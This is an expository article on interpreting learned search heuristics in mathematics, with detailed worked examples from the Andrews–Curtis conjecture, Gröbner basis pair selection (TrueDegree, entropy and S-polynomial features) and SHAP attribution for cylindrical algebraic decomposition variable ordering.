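# Interpreting learned heuristics in mathematics: can a network's search strategy become mathematical knowledge?

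## What is a learned heuristic, and what could be learned from it?

A heuristic is a rule for deciding what to try next in a search that is too big to finish. Chess players, mathematicians and the people who write algebra software all rely on heuristics. A learned heuristic is one that a computer has fitted, from examples or by trial and error, rather than one a person wrote. It is usually a neural network. The idea dates back to at least 1990, when Suttner and Ertel proposed a neural network for steering proof searches (cited in Loos, Irving and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Network Guided Proof Search*). Learned heuristics now often beat the rules that experts wrote by hand.

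If a network keeps picking good steps, its choices must track some regularity in the problems. Looking inside the network might reveal that regularity, which could be a piece of mathematics that nobody has noticed. Davies and colleagues made this idea prominent in 2021 with a network trained on knots. It is much less clear whether this works as a general method, partly because people mean several different things by "explaining" a network.

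### A search with three kinds of move

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe proving a theorem as looking for a path from known facts to the statement, and building a counterexample as finding a particular object in a vast set. The Andrews–Curtis conjecture, a problem in group theory from 1965, illustrates this well because its rules are simple enough to apply by hand.

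A position in the game is a pair of words in the letters x and y and their inverses. Each word stands for a product, and a pair is allowed only if setting both products equal to 1 forces x and y to equal 1. Mathematicians call such a pair a presentation. A player may multiply one word by the other, replace a word by its inverse, or conjugate a word, which means writing x, y, x⁻¹ or y⁻¹ in front of it and that symbol's inverse behind it. The goal is the pair (x, y). A player can reach it from (xy, y) in three moves, by inverting the second word to get (xy, y⁻¹), multiplying the first word by the second to get (x, y⁻¹), and inverting the second word again. The conjecture is that a player can reach the goal from every allowed position, and that the same is true with n letters and n words.

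With two letters there are 12 possible moves at every turn (two multiplications, two inversions and eight conjugations), and with n letters there are 3n². Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024), in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, count about 10²¹ sequences of just 20 moves. Sergei Gukov, a Caltech mathematician who works on the problem, told Scientific American that a solution could take millions or even billions of moves. The shortest unsolved presentation is AK(3), which has the relations x³ = y⁴ and xyx = yxy, with 13 letters in all. Fagan and McCammond (2026), in *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis counterexamples*, still call the conjecture "wide open, likely to be false".

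The obvious human heuristic is to assume that shorter pairs are closer to the solution, and always continue from the pair with the fewest letters. Programmers call this greedy search. In *The Two-Hump Problem*, Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) ran an improved version on 1,190 test presentations. It solved 604 of them with a limit of 10,000 positions each. Raising the limit to 1 million solved 36 more, and raising it to 10 million solved no others, which left 550 unsolved. Greedy search struggles when a path has to get longer before it gets shorter, because it puts off the steps that lengthen the pair.

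Shehper and colleagues also trained an agent, a program that chooses moves and receives a reward for success. It did not beat greedy search overall, but it solved two presentations that their classical searches had missed at first. One of these differs by a single symbol from a presentation equivalent to the unsolved AK(3), with x⁻¹ in place of x. So two presentations can look almost identical even when one is solvable and the other seems hopeless. The newer agent of Fagan and colleagues consistently finds shorter paths than the classical searches do, most clearly on the harder presentations. Something in that network improves on the rule "shorter is closer", and it would be useful to identify it.

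### Policies, values and where they come from

A policy scores the possible next steps, and a value function scores the current position by how much work remains or how likely success is. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, uses both to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). Its network takes in the facts established so far and the goals still open, then outputs a value and a list of promising tactics (small programs that each advance the proof). Each tactic subtracts one point, so a value of −12 is an estimate that about twelve tactics remain. The search then concentrates on the branches that look best. On old problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the fully trained network solved about 30% with only 300 simulated search steps,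 a rate that earlier versions did not reach with far more search.

Every search leaves a trace, the record of steps that the program tried, kept and abandoned. Traces suit supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce known answers. Loos and colleagues used traces from E, an automated theorem prover that repeatedly picks one clause (a logical statement in a standard form) from a growing set and works out its consequences. They trained a network to output values close to 1 for clauses that ended up in the proof and close to 0 for the rest. AlphaProof's training also includes a supervised stage, which uses about 300,000 proof states, each paired with the tactic that a human-written proof applied to it.

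In reinforcement learning, a program plays with its current policy and adjusts it based on the rewards it collects, so it needs no example answers to copy. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, defines the usual quantities. V(s) is the average total reward from position s under the current policy, with later rewards counting for less. Q(s, a) is the same average when the program first makes move a. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of that move, and training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

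That procedure doesn't refer to human play, which is why its results can surprise people. Halverson describes an agent that searched for consistent models in string theory. On one task it rediscovered a trick that physicists already used. On another, where physicists had no strategy, it reached the goal twice as efficiently as a baseline modelled on human practice. By contrast, a network trained only on human proofs may contain little beyond human habits.

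Either kind of training ties the heuristic to a distribution, the population of problems on which it was trained or tested, and it may fail on problems outside that population. The distribution can also limit what there is to find in the network. For example, one could make practice problems for the Andrews–Curtis game by scrambling the goal position, as with a Rubik's cube. Fagan and colleagues found that greedy search solves these easily. A network trained on them could get a perfect score after learning only that shorter positions are closer to the goal.

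### Wrong heuristics, right answers

A bad heuristic wastes time, but it need not produce false mathematics. If an agent reaches (x, y), anyone can check the result by replaying the moves, however the agent chose them. The same is true of knots. A braid word is a string of symbols that records how strands cross, and joining the ends of the strands gives a knot or a set of linked loops. Halverson describes an agent that rewrites braid words by permitted moves until no symbols are left, which proves that the knot was an unknotted loop. He calls this pattern "search hard, verify trivially". In AlphaProof, Lean's kernel checks the finished proof without using the network.

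In computer algebra the separation often goes further, because every available choice leads to a correct answer. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) gives the example of cylindrical algebraic decomposition, an algorithm that divides space into cells so that testing one point per cell settles a question about polynomials. The algorithm needs an order for the variables. For many questions any order gives a correct answer, but in one small example with two variables, one order produces 13 cells and the other 89. Buchberger's algorithm for Gröbner bases, a standard way of simplifying systems of polynomial equations, leaves a similar choice open at every step, and a network can make that choice without making the answer wrong.

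This changes when the network produces the answer itself. Kera and colleagues trained one to output Gröbner bases directly. Shafiq and colleagues point out that it is easy to check that such an output is a Gröbner basis, but hard to check that it is one for the original equations.

Efficiency still matters, and in an open-ended search it can decide whether an answer ever arrives. A failed search proves nothing. Bridson and Lishak showed that some solvable presentations need a number of moves that grows faster than exponentially with their length. Shehper and colleagues work out that their bound at length 13 would be 65,536 moves, whereas the solutions that earlier searches had found all ran to fewer than 1,000. (AK(3) is not among the presentations that the theorem covers, so this is a warning and not an estimate.)

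The heuristic is also slow to run. Loos and colleagues note that E could perform hundreds or thousands of ordinary steps in the time their network took to evaluate one clause. A one-line rule takes almost no time to run, which is a practical reason to want one even if it offers no insight.

### Three things one might explain

Suppose an agent solves a presentation that nobody had solved before. A mathematician can study the list of moves as they would a colleague's proof, without access to the network, and may find a trick that works for a whole family of presentations. They can also study the function the network computes to learn which features of the two words raise or lower a move's score. Or they can look for the reason this function does well on these presentations, which would be a fact about groups.

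It is easy to confuse what a learned function does with why it does it. Halverson reports that the unknotting agent relied on braid relations more than on one of the other kinds of move, and calls this "a statement about the geometry of unknotting". The finding certainly describes the agent, and it may also reflect the geometry, but an agent can also pick up a habit from its rewards or its training problems.

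Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish two checks. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the network actually computes. Neither check uses the structure of the phenomenon, so they argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfect predictor leaves open whether the model gets its results the way the world does. Freiesleben, Molnar and König (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, are more hopeful. They hold that suitable methods reveal relevant aspects of the probability distribution behind the data. The two positions differ less than they appear to, because for a search heuristic that distribution is the population of training problems, and knowledge about it is useful but not yet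 a theorem.

Oh and Jin have the empirical sciences in mind, where the missing support must come from theory or experiment. Mathematics has an easier option, which is proof. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, illustrates this with the work of Davies and colleagues on knots. Mathematicians can use an opaque network to decide where to look, and the theorem then rests on its proof, not on the network. But the proof does not show that the theorem explains why the network did well.

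### What an explanation could yield

The possible products differ a good deal in ambition.

- A human-level heuristic is a rule about as short as those experts write, usable without the network, such as TrueDegree, a selection rule for Gröbner basis computation that people wrote after studying the agent in *Learning selection strategies in Buchberger's algorithm* (2020).
- A conjecture can come out and later get a proof, as with a condition for the symmetry group E₆ to appear in certain string theory models, which the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts among the earliest cases.
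- An explicit algorithm is what *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extracts from a trained model, for a map between lattice paths.
- A concept that people can teach one another would be the largest prize, something like Euler's idea of counting the bridges at each landmass in Königsberg.

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2025) gives a reason not to expect too much on that last count. He distinguishes implicit concepts, which change the order in which a solver tries the available moves, from explicit concepts, which add new moves. A policy is a collection of implicit concepts. His example is the problem of whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Trying placements one after another would take impractically long. A colouring argument, which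 even the best ranking of placements does not contain, shows at once that they can't, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the board now has 32 of one and 30 of the other.

The Andrews–Curtis work offers some support. Fagan and colleagues let greedy search splice one whole word into the other as a single move, and they put presentations into a standard form. With these changes, the search needed no more than 614 positions to solve everything that had previously needed a budget of a million. People made both changes, and the search still used the heuristic "shorter is closer".

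But the argument is incomplete, because although a policy's output only ranks the old moves, the network has to compute something to produce that ranking. A network trained to abandon hopeless boards early might well be counting colours internally. Finding out requires tools that examine the network's internal computation.

### Tools for looking inside

Attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the network's output. Shafiq and colleagues describe networks that predict whether a given integration method in the algebra system Maple will work on an expression. For one method, the symbol for a particular function contributed heavily to predictions of failure. The method does not cover that function, and Maple's hand-written check had missed this. But the scores mostly explained little, probably because combinations of symbols matter more than single ones.

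A probe is a simple model trained to predict a given quantity from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. For example, one could take a network that recognises unknotted braid words and test whether a linear probe recovers the degree of the Jones polynomial, a knot invariant. Halverson's report that the confidence of such networks tracks that degree suggests it would. However, someone must name the quantity before a probe can be trained to predict it. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), a study of small networks trained on group operations, avoids this difficulty by using groups whose structure is already known, and calls "knowing what to look for in the first place" the main technical challenge.

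Ablation means removing part of a network's computation to see whether the output changes. For example, a researcher could delete one component from an Andrews–Curtis agent and run it again on the same presentations. If the agent makes the same moves, that is evidence against any explanation that gives the component a leading role.

Activation patching replaces values inside a network with values from a different input instead of deleting them. In a *PatternMiner* (2026) experiment, two AI agents saw the same predictions from a network trained on Schubert structure constants, which are whole numbers that arise in counting geometric intersections. One agent also saw what happened when the experimenters exchanged the output of an attention head, one component of the network, between two examples. Each agent then wrote a rule for changing a permutation so that the constant is positive. The rule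 based on predictions alone worked on 174 of 249 unseen pairs of examples, and the rule that also drew on patching worked on 214. The experiment directly tests whether examining a network's internals helps, but the evidence is thin because it compares only two rules.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a trained network's whole algorithm from its weights and activations. This requires much more than listing important features. Even so, Oh and Jin would say that a complete account of the circuit is an account only of the network.

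A faithful explanation of a model can have no mathematical content. In a widely used collection of three-variable problems for cylindrical algebraic decomposition, one variable order was the best choice far more often than the other five. Shafiq and colleagues report that models trained on this collection did badly once researchers balanced the data. "It mostly picks that order" could accurately describe such a model, but the description contains no algebra. Conversely, an explanation that fits a model poorly can still provide a useful rule. TrueDegree's criterion fits only about 48% of the choices made by the agent that inspired it, yet the rule beats the standard one that *Learning selection strategies in Buchberger's algorithm* used as its benchmark.

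## What did a network learn about computing Gröbner bases?

TrueDegree only chooses which pair of polynomials an algorithm should combine next. People had used hand-written rules to make that choice for decades before anyone trained a network to do it. Readers need to know those rules and the algorithm to judge what the network added.

### The algorithm

The equations x³ + y² = 0 and x²y − 1 = 0 generate an ideal, which is the set of all polynomials made by multiplying each left-hand side by any polynomial and adding the results. Every polynomial in the ideal must be 0 at every solution of the equations. Many questions about a system of equations depend on whether a particular polynomial is in its ideal. For example, if the ideal contains the constant 1, the system has no solution, because 1 would have to equal 0.

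With one variable, one can answer such questions by doing long division and checking whether the remainder is 0. With several variables, one must first decide which term of a polynomial is its leading term. Under a common convention called grevlex, it is the term with the highest total degree or, if degrees are equal, the term with the lower power of the last variable. Division then repeatedly subtracts multiples of the generators to cancel leading terms, until no more can be cancelled this way.

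Division can miss members of the ideal, though. The polynomial y³ + x belongs to the ideal above, because it equals y(x³ + y²) − x(x²y − 1). But division leaves it unchanged, since neither x³ nor x²y divides y³ or x. A Gröbner basis is a set of polynomials that generates the same ideal and for which division leaves a remainder of 0 exactly when the polynomial being divided is in the ideal.

Bruno Buchberger gave a method for building one in his 1965 thesis. It systematically looks for combinations like the one that produced y³ + x. For two polynomials f and g, let L be the least common multiple of their leading monomials (a monomial is a product of powers of the variables, such as x²y), and write LT for a leading term. The S-polynomial of f and g is

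S(f, g) = (L / LT(f)) · f − (L / LT(g)) · g.

The subtraction cancels both leading terms. In the example L is x³y, and the S-polynomial is y³ + x.

Buchberger's algorithm keeps a queue of pairs of polynomials, called S-pairs. It takes one pair, computes its S-polynomial and divides that by the current set. If the remainder isn't 0, the remainder joins the set and forms new pairs with the members already there. When the queue is empty, the set is a Gröbner basis.

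In the example, adding y³ + x to the set creates two new pairs. A standard shortcut discards the pair with x³ + y², because the leading monomials x³ and y³ have no variable in common. The other pair gives −x³ − y², which reduces to 0 in one step. So the basis is x³ + y², x²y − 1 and y³ + x, and the run took three polynomial additions or subtractions. This example left little choice about which pair to process next. With ten starting polynomials there are up to 45 pairs, and a bad choice can add polynomials that a better order would have avoided, each of which creates more pairs.

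### The rules people wrote

Four hand-written rules serve as benchmarks in this work.

- First treats the queue as a queue, and takes the oldest pair.
- Degree takes the pair whose least common multiple L has the lowest total degree.
- Normal, which Buchberger defined in 1979, takes the pair whose L comes lowest in the chosen order of monomials. Under grevlex this is Degree with a finer way of breaking ties.
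- Sugar, from 1991, uses the degree that L would have had if someone had first padded the input polynomials with an extra variable, so that all the terms in each had equal degree.

The choice of strategy matters a good deal. *Noncommutative Involutive Bases* reports a computation in which the algorithm processed 320 S-polynomials under grevlex with no strategy, 61 with Normal and 54 with Sugar.

The reasoning behind Degree is that a monomial of low degree divides more monomials than one of high degree does. A new polynomial with a low-degree leading term will therefore help with more of the divisions to come. Ideally one would pick the pair whose remainder has the lowest degree, but finding the remainder means doing the division, which is the expensive part. Shafiq, England and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Homogeneity Entropy Select S-Pairs in Buchberger's Algorithm*, set out the way round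 this. Under an order like grevlex,

degree of remainder ≤ degree of S-polynomial ≤ degree of L.

The last number depends only on the two leading monomials, so Degree uses it in place of the first. The middle number is a closer estimate, but it requires computing the S-polynomial. Modern versions of the algorithm discard many pairs without processing them, so computing S-polynomials for the whole queue wastes some work, which the classical rules avoid.

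### A network that scores pairs

Peifer, Stillman and Halpern-Leistner (2020), in *Learning Selection Strategies in Buchberger's Algorithm*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to make this choice. They restricted the problems to binomials, meaning polynomials with at most two terms. Everything the algorithm derives from binomials also has at most two terms, so the network's input has a fixed width.

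With three variables, each pair becomes a row of 12 numbers, the exponents of x, y and z in each of the four terms. For instance, the pair xy⁶ + 9y²z⁴ and z⁴ + 13z becomes 1, 6, 0, 0, 2, 4, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 1. The row omits the coefficients 9 and 13. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units turns each row into a single score, and the agent picks a pair with a probability that rises with its score. The network scores each pair without any information about the rest of the queue. Like Degree and Normal, it is a formula that assigns each pair a number, but it is a longer formula.

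The reward was −1 for each polynomial addition or subtraction used to process the chosen pair, so the small example above would have scored −3. Peifer and colleagues set the value function during training to the number of additions that Degree would take to finish from the current position. Training ran for 2,500 rounds of 100 systems each.

Their main test bed, called 3-20-10 weighted, consists of systems of ten binomials in three variables with total degree up to 20. "Weighted" means that the generator picks a degree first and then a monomial of that degree, which makes low degrees more common. (An earlier draft labels the same results "uniform".) On 10,000 fresh systems the agent averaged 85.6 additions, while Degree and Normal both averaged 136, Sugar 161, random choice 178 and First 187. The agent needed 37% fewer additions than the best human rules, and its results varied less, with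 a standard deviation of 27.3 against 50.9 for Degree. Across four distributions of random binomials, the reduction ranged from 22% to 37%.

Human heuristics, like learned ones, can be suited to a particular distribution of problems. Peifer and colleagues suggest that people adopted Sugar because it did well on a known collection of hard examples. Random binomials don't resemble those examples, which may explain why Sugar did poorly on them.

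### From the agent to TrueDegree

To find out how the agent chose pairs, Peifer and colleagues proposed simple rules and measured how often its choices matched them. Over 10,000 runs, the agent picked a pair consistent with the Degree strategy 43.5% of the time and a pair whose S-polynomial had the lowest degree available 48.3% of the time. When at least one pair had a single-term S-polynomial, it picked such a pair 31.7% of the time. Later researchers studying another choice in computer algebra, the variable order in cylindrical algebraic decomposition, started from feature-importance scores instead of proposed rules.

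These figures are hard to interpret on their own. They overlap, since one pair can satisfy all three descriptions. Several pairs often tie, and a short queue makes agreement easy, so the reader would need to know how often a random choice matches each rule. The agent also samples its choices, so some of the disagreement may be random. And 31.7% is a weak preference for single-term S-polynomials.

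Writing the rules as code and running them without the network gave better evidence. Following Degree, but taking a single-term S-polynomial whenever there is one, averaged 134.2 additions, about 1% fewer than Degree alone. TrueDegree, which takes the pair whose S-polynomial has the lowest degree, averaged 120.3, or 12% fewer than Degree.

The two degree rules can disagree even on a small system, such as these four polynomials:

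x³ + y³, x²y + y³, z⁴ + z, yz³ + z.

For the first two, L is x³y, of degree 4. For the last two, L is yz⁴, of degree 5, and every other pair has an L of degree 6 or 7. So Degree picks the first two. Their S-polynomial is

y(x³ + y³) − x(x²y + y³) = y⁴ − xy³,

which still has degree 4. The last two give

y(z⁴ + z) − z(yz³ + z) = yz − z²,

of degree 2, so TrueDegree picks them. The reward is immediate in this case. The leading monomial yz divides yz³, and subtracting z²(yz − z²) from yz³ + z leaves z⁴ + z, which is already in the set. One of the four original polynomials has become redundant. Degree's choice adds a polynomial with leading term xy³, which divides none of the terms already there.

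In the chain of inequalities above, TrueDegree replaces the outer bound with the inner one. The rule can be justified mathematically without reference to the network, and in hindsight it looks like an obvious refinement of Degree. Yet according to England (2022), in *SC-Square*, strategies of this kind "had never been studied", perhaps because people rarely examine S-polynomials before reducing them. The network contributed by prompting someone to examine them at that stage.

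The score counts additions only for the pairs that a rule chooses. It leaves out the work TrueDegree does to compute S-polynomials for pairs it then passes over, which the classical rules were designed to avoid. That work is only a little arithmetic on exponents for binomials, but it could be substantial for long polynomials.

Peifer and colleagues also tested the agent and the rule on systems that were not binomial. TrueDegree still beat the benchmark, while the agent did far worse on average. The agent was trained on binomials, and its 12-number input has room for only two terms per polynomial, so it cannot use the later terms of a longer one. The rule uses the degree of an S-polynomial, which means the same thing however many terms there are. The strongest argument for extracting a rule is that this one kept working outside the training distribution, even though the agent was much better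 than the rule within it.

### Testing the S-polynomial idea

If the degree of the S-polynomial is informative, other facts about it might be as well. Shafiq and colleagues pursued this idea in their entropy study, crediting the 2020 interpretation for it. Their rule, which uses no network, computes the Shannon entropy of the degrees of all the terms in an S-polynomial, a measure of how evenly the terms spread over different degrees. It selects the pair with the lowest entropy, so it favours S-polynomials whose terms all have the same degree.

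On six sets of 1,000 random systems, the classical rules took roughly 3 to 12 times as long as the entropy rule, even counting the time spent computing the S-polynomials. So at least on random systems, looking at S-polynomials first can save more time than it takes. On 94 systems from real applications, the result reversed. Sugar failed to finish 33 of them within ten minutes, and the entropy rule 38. On the 55 that every rule finished, Sugar took just under 4 minutes in total and the entropy rule took 11.

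The worked example shows how the entropy rule can go wrong. Each of y⁴ − xy³ and yz − z² has all its terms in one degree, so both have entropy 0, and the rule picks the older pair. Shafiq and colleagues found the same problem in the real systems where the rule did worst. Many candidates had nearly equal entropy, and the oldest pair often took a lot of computation. They also generated random systems with the same sizes and degrees as the real ones, and on these Degree, Sugar and the entropy rule finished within a minute of one another. Much of the reversal therefore comes from the size and shape of the polynomials, but Sugar's clear lead on the real systems seems to depend on their algebraic structure too.

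Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) tested the 2020 reading more directly in *Feature Engineered Reinforcement Learning for S-pair Selection in Buchberger's Algorithm*. They trained two kinds of agent that differed only in their input. One kind received 17 statistics of the S-polynomial, including its highest degree, its number of terms and the entropy of its degrees. The other received the same statistics for both polynomials in the pair, 34 numbers in all. Because these statistics apply to a polynomial of any length, the agents were not limited to binomials.

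They also retrained the 2020 design on the same systems, giving it the exponents of the first three terms of each polynomial. For each of five distributions, the table shows the number of additions plus the number of pairs processed, averaged over 2,000 test systems, and the total time to solve all 2,000. Normal was the best classical rule on all five.

| Distribution | Normal | Retrained 2020 design | Pair statistics | S-polynomial statistics | Time, Normal | Time, S-polynomial statistics |
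|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-5-10 | 61 | 58 | 59 | 49 | 2.1 s | 3.1 s |
| 3-10-3 | 196 | 233 | 309 | 220 | 18.7 s | 28.6 s |
| 3-10-10 | 278 | 172 | 173 | 148 | 12.6 s | 10.1 s |
| 3-15-10 | 1,176 | 795 | 663 | 642 | 97.1 s | 61.2 s |
| 4-5-10 | 157 | 134 | 137 | 107 | 6.1 s | 7.2 s |

The S-polynomial statistics did better than the pair statistics on all five distributions, by 3.2% to 28.9%, with half as many inputs. The gains of about 14% to 22% on three of the distributions are more convincing than the smallest and largest gains. The 28.9% gain is on 3-10-3, where the median system took slightly more work with S-polynomial statistics (59 against 56), so the gain comes from avoiding a few very bad runs. The 3.2% gain is on 3-15-10, where the work varies enormously from one system to the next.

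3-10-3 is also the one distribution where every learned policy lost to Normal. Shafiq and colleagues attribute this to the short queue. With three starting polynomials, there are only three to five pairs to choose from at any step, which leaves little room to improve on Normal's choices. Their transfer experiment casts doubt on that explanation. A policy with S-polynomial statistics trained on 3-10-10 scored 188 on the 3-10-3 systems, better than both Normal and the policy trained on 3-10-3 itself. So a better policy than Normal existed for these systems, and training on them had failed to find it. The transferred policy also did better on 3-15-10, scoring about 403 against 642 for the policy trained on that distribution. Since the choice of training set can change scores this much, a 3.2% difference between feature sets looks unreliable.

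The S-polynomial agent did less well when measured by running time. Normal was faster on three of the five distributions, but clearly slower on 3-15-10, where the computations are longest. The S-polynomial agent took between 2% less and 22% more time than the retrained 2020 design. The time saved by better choices only roughly offset the time spent on extra computation.

Peifer's 2021 thesis found that the 2020 agent, trained on binomials, beat the benchmarks on some general systems and did badly on others. After training on general systems, with one more term per polynomial, the same design beat every classical rule on four of the five distributions. The exponents of the first few terms evidently carry a lot of information, and the 2020 agent struggled with longer polynomials because it had learned to use those exponents only on binomials.

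All this supports the 2020 reading in one respect, since the S-polynomial contains information that helps in choosing a pair even beyond binomials. But Shafiq and colleagues didn't include TrueDegree among their baselines. The highest degree is one of the 17 statistics, so their agent could have reproduced TrueDegree from that input alone, or it could have relied on others. Running TrueDegree on the same 10,000 test systems would show how much of the agent's advantage this short rule accounts for.

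### What TrueDegree leaves out

On the original binomials, the agent used about 50 fewer additions per system than Degree. TrueDegree used about 16 fewer, a little under a third of the agent's improvement. An experiment in the 2020 paper makes it unlikely that the agent does what TrueDegree does and then adds refinements.

Peifer and colleagues trained a version of the agent that received only the leading monomial of each polynomial. TrueDegree relies on the degree of the S-polynomial, which depends on the terms left after the leading ones cancel, so this agent could not calculate it. It still averaged 90.0 additions, achieving more than 90% of the full agent's saving.

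The second agent may work differently from the first, so its result doesn't prove that the first ignored S-polynomials. But it shows that a rule can do much better than TrueDegree with less information. Two leading monomials in three variables amount to six whole numbers, the same six that Degree and Normal use. The human rules get 136 from these numbers and the network gets 90, and none of the three candidate rules explains the difference.

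The network also doesn't have to be big. In a search over network sizes, one with only 4 hidden units averaged around 100 additions during training. It has fewer than 60 parameters, compared with roughly 1,800 in the full network. This small network would be a natural place to look for a second rule, since a person could plot each hidden unit's output and try to name what it measures.

A related attempt to explain what agents had learned, however, had little success. In *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations*, Bunch, Ergür and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose the monomial order itself, the convention that decides which term of a polynomial leads. On one family of equations from systems biology, the learned orders reduced the estimated amount of computation by 71% on average compared with the grevlex order. Using a separate synthetic set of over 100 problems,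 the researchers then tried to imitate the agents with short symbolic expressions and with soft decision trees, which blend a series of simple yes-or-no tests. The results suggested that the agents rely on a fairly small subset of the exponents, but neither method reproduced their full behaviour. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents exploit geometric structure that such simple models can't express.

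That conclusion may be right for monomial orders, but copying an agent's behaviour is a stricter standard than TrueDegree met. For pair selection, the leading-monomial agent suggests a clear target, which is a formula in six exponents that brings the number of additions well below 120. Such a formula may be too long to use, but a network with 4 hidden units already gets to about 100 additions using twelve exponents.

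## Can feature-importance scores yield a heuristic people can use?

People found TrueDegree by guessing at simple rules and counting how often an agent's choices fitted them. In *Explainable AI Insights for Symbolic Computation*, Pickering, Del Rio Almajano and colleagues (2023) tried to replace the guessing with a standard attribution tool. They applied it to the choice of variable order in cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), where experts already had good rules to compare against.

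### Why the order matters

CAD takes a set of polynomials and cuts space into cells on which no polynomial changes sign. It first removes the variables one at a time, a step called projection. Each removal produces new polynomials in the remaining variables, and their roots mark where the arrangement of curves changes, such as where two curves cross or one turns back. Once a single variable remains, the algorithm cuts its line at the roots of the polynomials in that variable. It then puts the variables back one by one, building a stack of cells above each existing cell.

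Pickering and colleagues illustrate the effect of the order with the curve

2y = x⁵ + 5x⁴ + 5x³ − 5x² − 6x.

Suppose the algorithm removes y first. Every x has exactly one y on the curve, so nothing changes along the x-axis and there is nowhere to cut. The result is 3 cells: the curve, the region above it and the region below. If the algorithm removes x first, it has to work with horizontal lines, which meet the curve between one and five times. The number changes at the heights of the curve's four turning points, so the algorithm cuts the y-axis there and builds a separate stack over each piece. Pickering and colleagues count 57 cells. (They list 18 regions, 27 segments and 12 points. Counting by hand gives 29 segments and a total of 59, which hardly changes the contrast.)

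The variable order also affects running time. *Revisiting Variable Ordering for Real Quantifier Elimination using Machine Learning* (2023) gives a pair of polynomials in four variables for which one order produces 3,373 cells in 5 seconds and another produces 43,235 cells in 93 seconds. The number of possible orders grows from 6 for three variables to 24 for four, so trying them all soon takes more time than it saves.

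### The experts' rules

Christopher Brown proposed the best-known rule in 2004. It removes the variable whose highest power is lowest. It breaks ties by comparing, for each variable, the highest total degree of the terms containing it, and then the number of those terms. The idea is to keep the next set of polynomials small.

Del Río and England (2022), in *New heuristic to choose a cylindrical algebraic decomposition variable ordering*, derived a rule from a bound on the number of cells. A polynomial of degree d in x has at most d real roots. Let D be the sum of the degrees in x of all the polynomials in the current set. Together they cut a line into at most 2D + 1 cells, namely D points and the D + 1 intervals around them. Since every cell carries a stack, the bounds multiply, and a CAD in n variables has at most

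(2D₁ + 1)(2D₂ + 1) … (2Dₙ + 1)

cells, where each D refers to the polynomials present when the algorithm removes that variable. Choosing the order with the lowest bound works well, but it requires the projections for every order. Their cheaper rule, gmods, removes the variable with the lowest D, projects, and repeats.

The two rules give different orders for the pair x₃³ + x₂³ + x₂ − x₁⁴ and x₂³ − x₁. Both remove x₃ first, which leaves x₂³ + x₂ − x₁⁴ and x₂³ − x₁. The highest power of x₂ is 3 and that of x₁ is 4, so Brown's rule removes x₂ next. But the degrees of x₂ add up to 6 and those of x₁ to 5, so gmods removes x₁. The gmods order also has the lowest bound of the six possible orders, 7 × 11 × 29 = 2,233 cells.

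### Sharing out the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a form of attribution based on Shapley values from game theory. A Shapley value divides the result of a game among the players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the input features, and the result v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in the set S. With n features, the credit for feature i is

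φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In other words, one adds the features in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when i arrives.

In an invented example, a model outputs its confidence that the variable x should go first. Its features are A, the sum of the degrees of x; B, their average; and C, the number of terms containing x. For a given set of polynomials, B is A divided by a constant, so we assume the model gets the same information from either. Its output is 0.2 with no features, 0.3 with C alone, 0.6 with A, B or both but not C, and 0.8 with C and at least one of A and B.

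The three features can be added in six orders. C adds 0.1 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.2 in the other four, so its credit is 1.0/6, or about 0.17. A adds 0.4 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.5 in the one where it comes after C but before B. In the remaining three orders B is already there, so A adds nothing. Its credit is 1.3/6, or about 0.22, and B's is the same. The three credits add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.8 and 0.2. Without B in the model, A's credit would be 0.45, so including the duplicate cuts it by about half.

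A model with 81 features has about 2.4 × 10²⁴ feature subsets, far too many to try, so the SHAP software estimates the importance scores. A trained model also can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills them in with values from other examples.

### From 81 features to a rule

Each of the 81 features starts with one of three values for every term of a polynomial: the degree of a variable, whether the variable appears, or the total degree of the term if the variable appears in it. These values are combined within each polynomial by taking the sum, average or maximum, and the results are combined across the polynomials in one of the same three ways. That makes 27 features per variable. For example, SumMaxV adds up the highest degree of the variable in each polynomial, which equals the D that gmods uses.

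Pickering and colleagues trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a support vector machine and a small neural network to choose one of the six orders from these features. The training set was 2,947 random problems generated to resemble industrial ones. At first, two of the orders were the right answer too often, and the SHAP scores mostly reflected the models' bias towards them. Shuffling the variable names removed the imbalance.

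They then ran SHAP on 100 test problems, which took ten seconds for the decision tree and almost twelve hours for the support vector machine. For each model, they added up the magnitudes of each feature's contributions. A rule shouldn't depend on what the variables are called, so they pooled the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃, which reduced the 81 features to 27. They also pooled features that always rank the variables identically, such as a sum and the matching average, which left 18. This second pooling deals with the problem of duplicates in the toy example.

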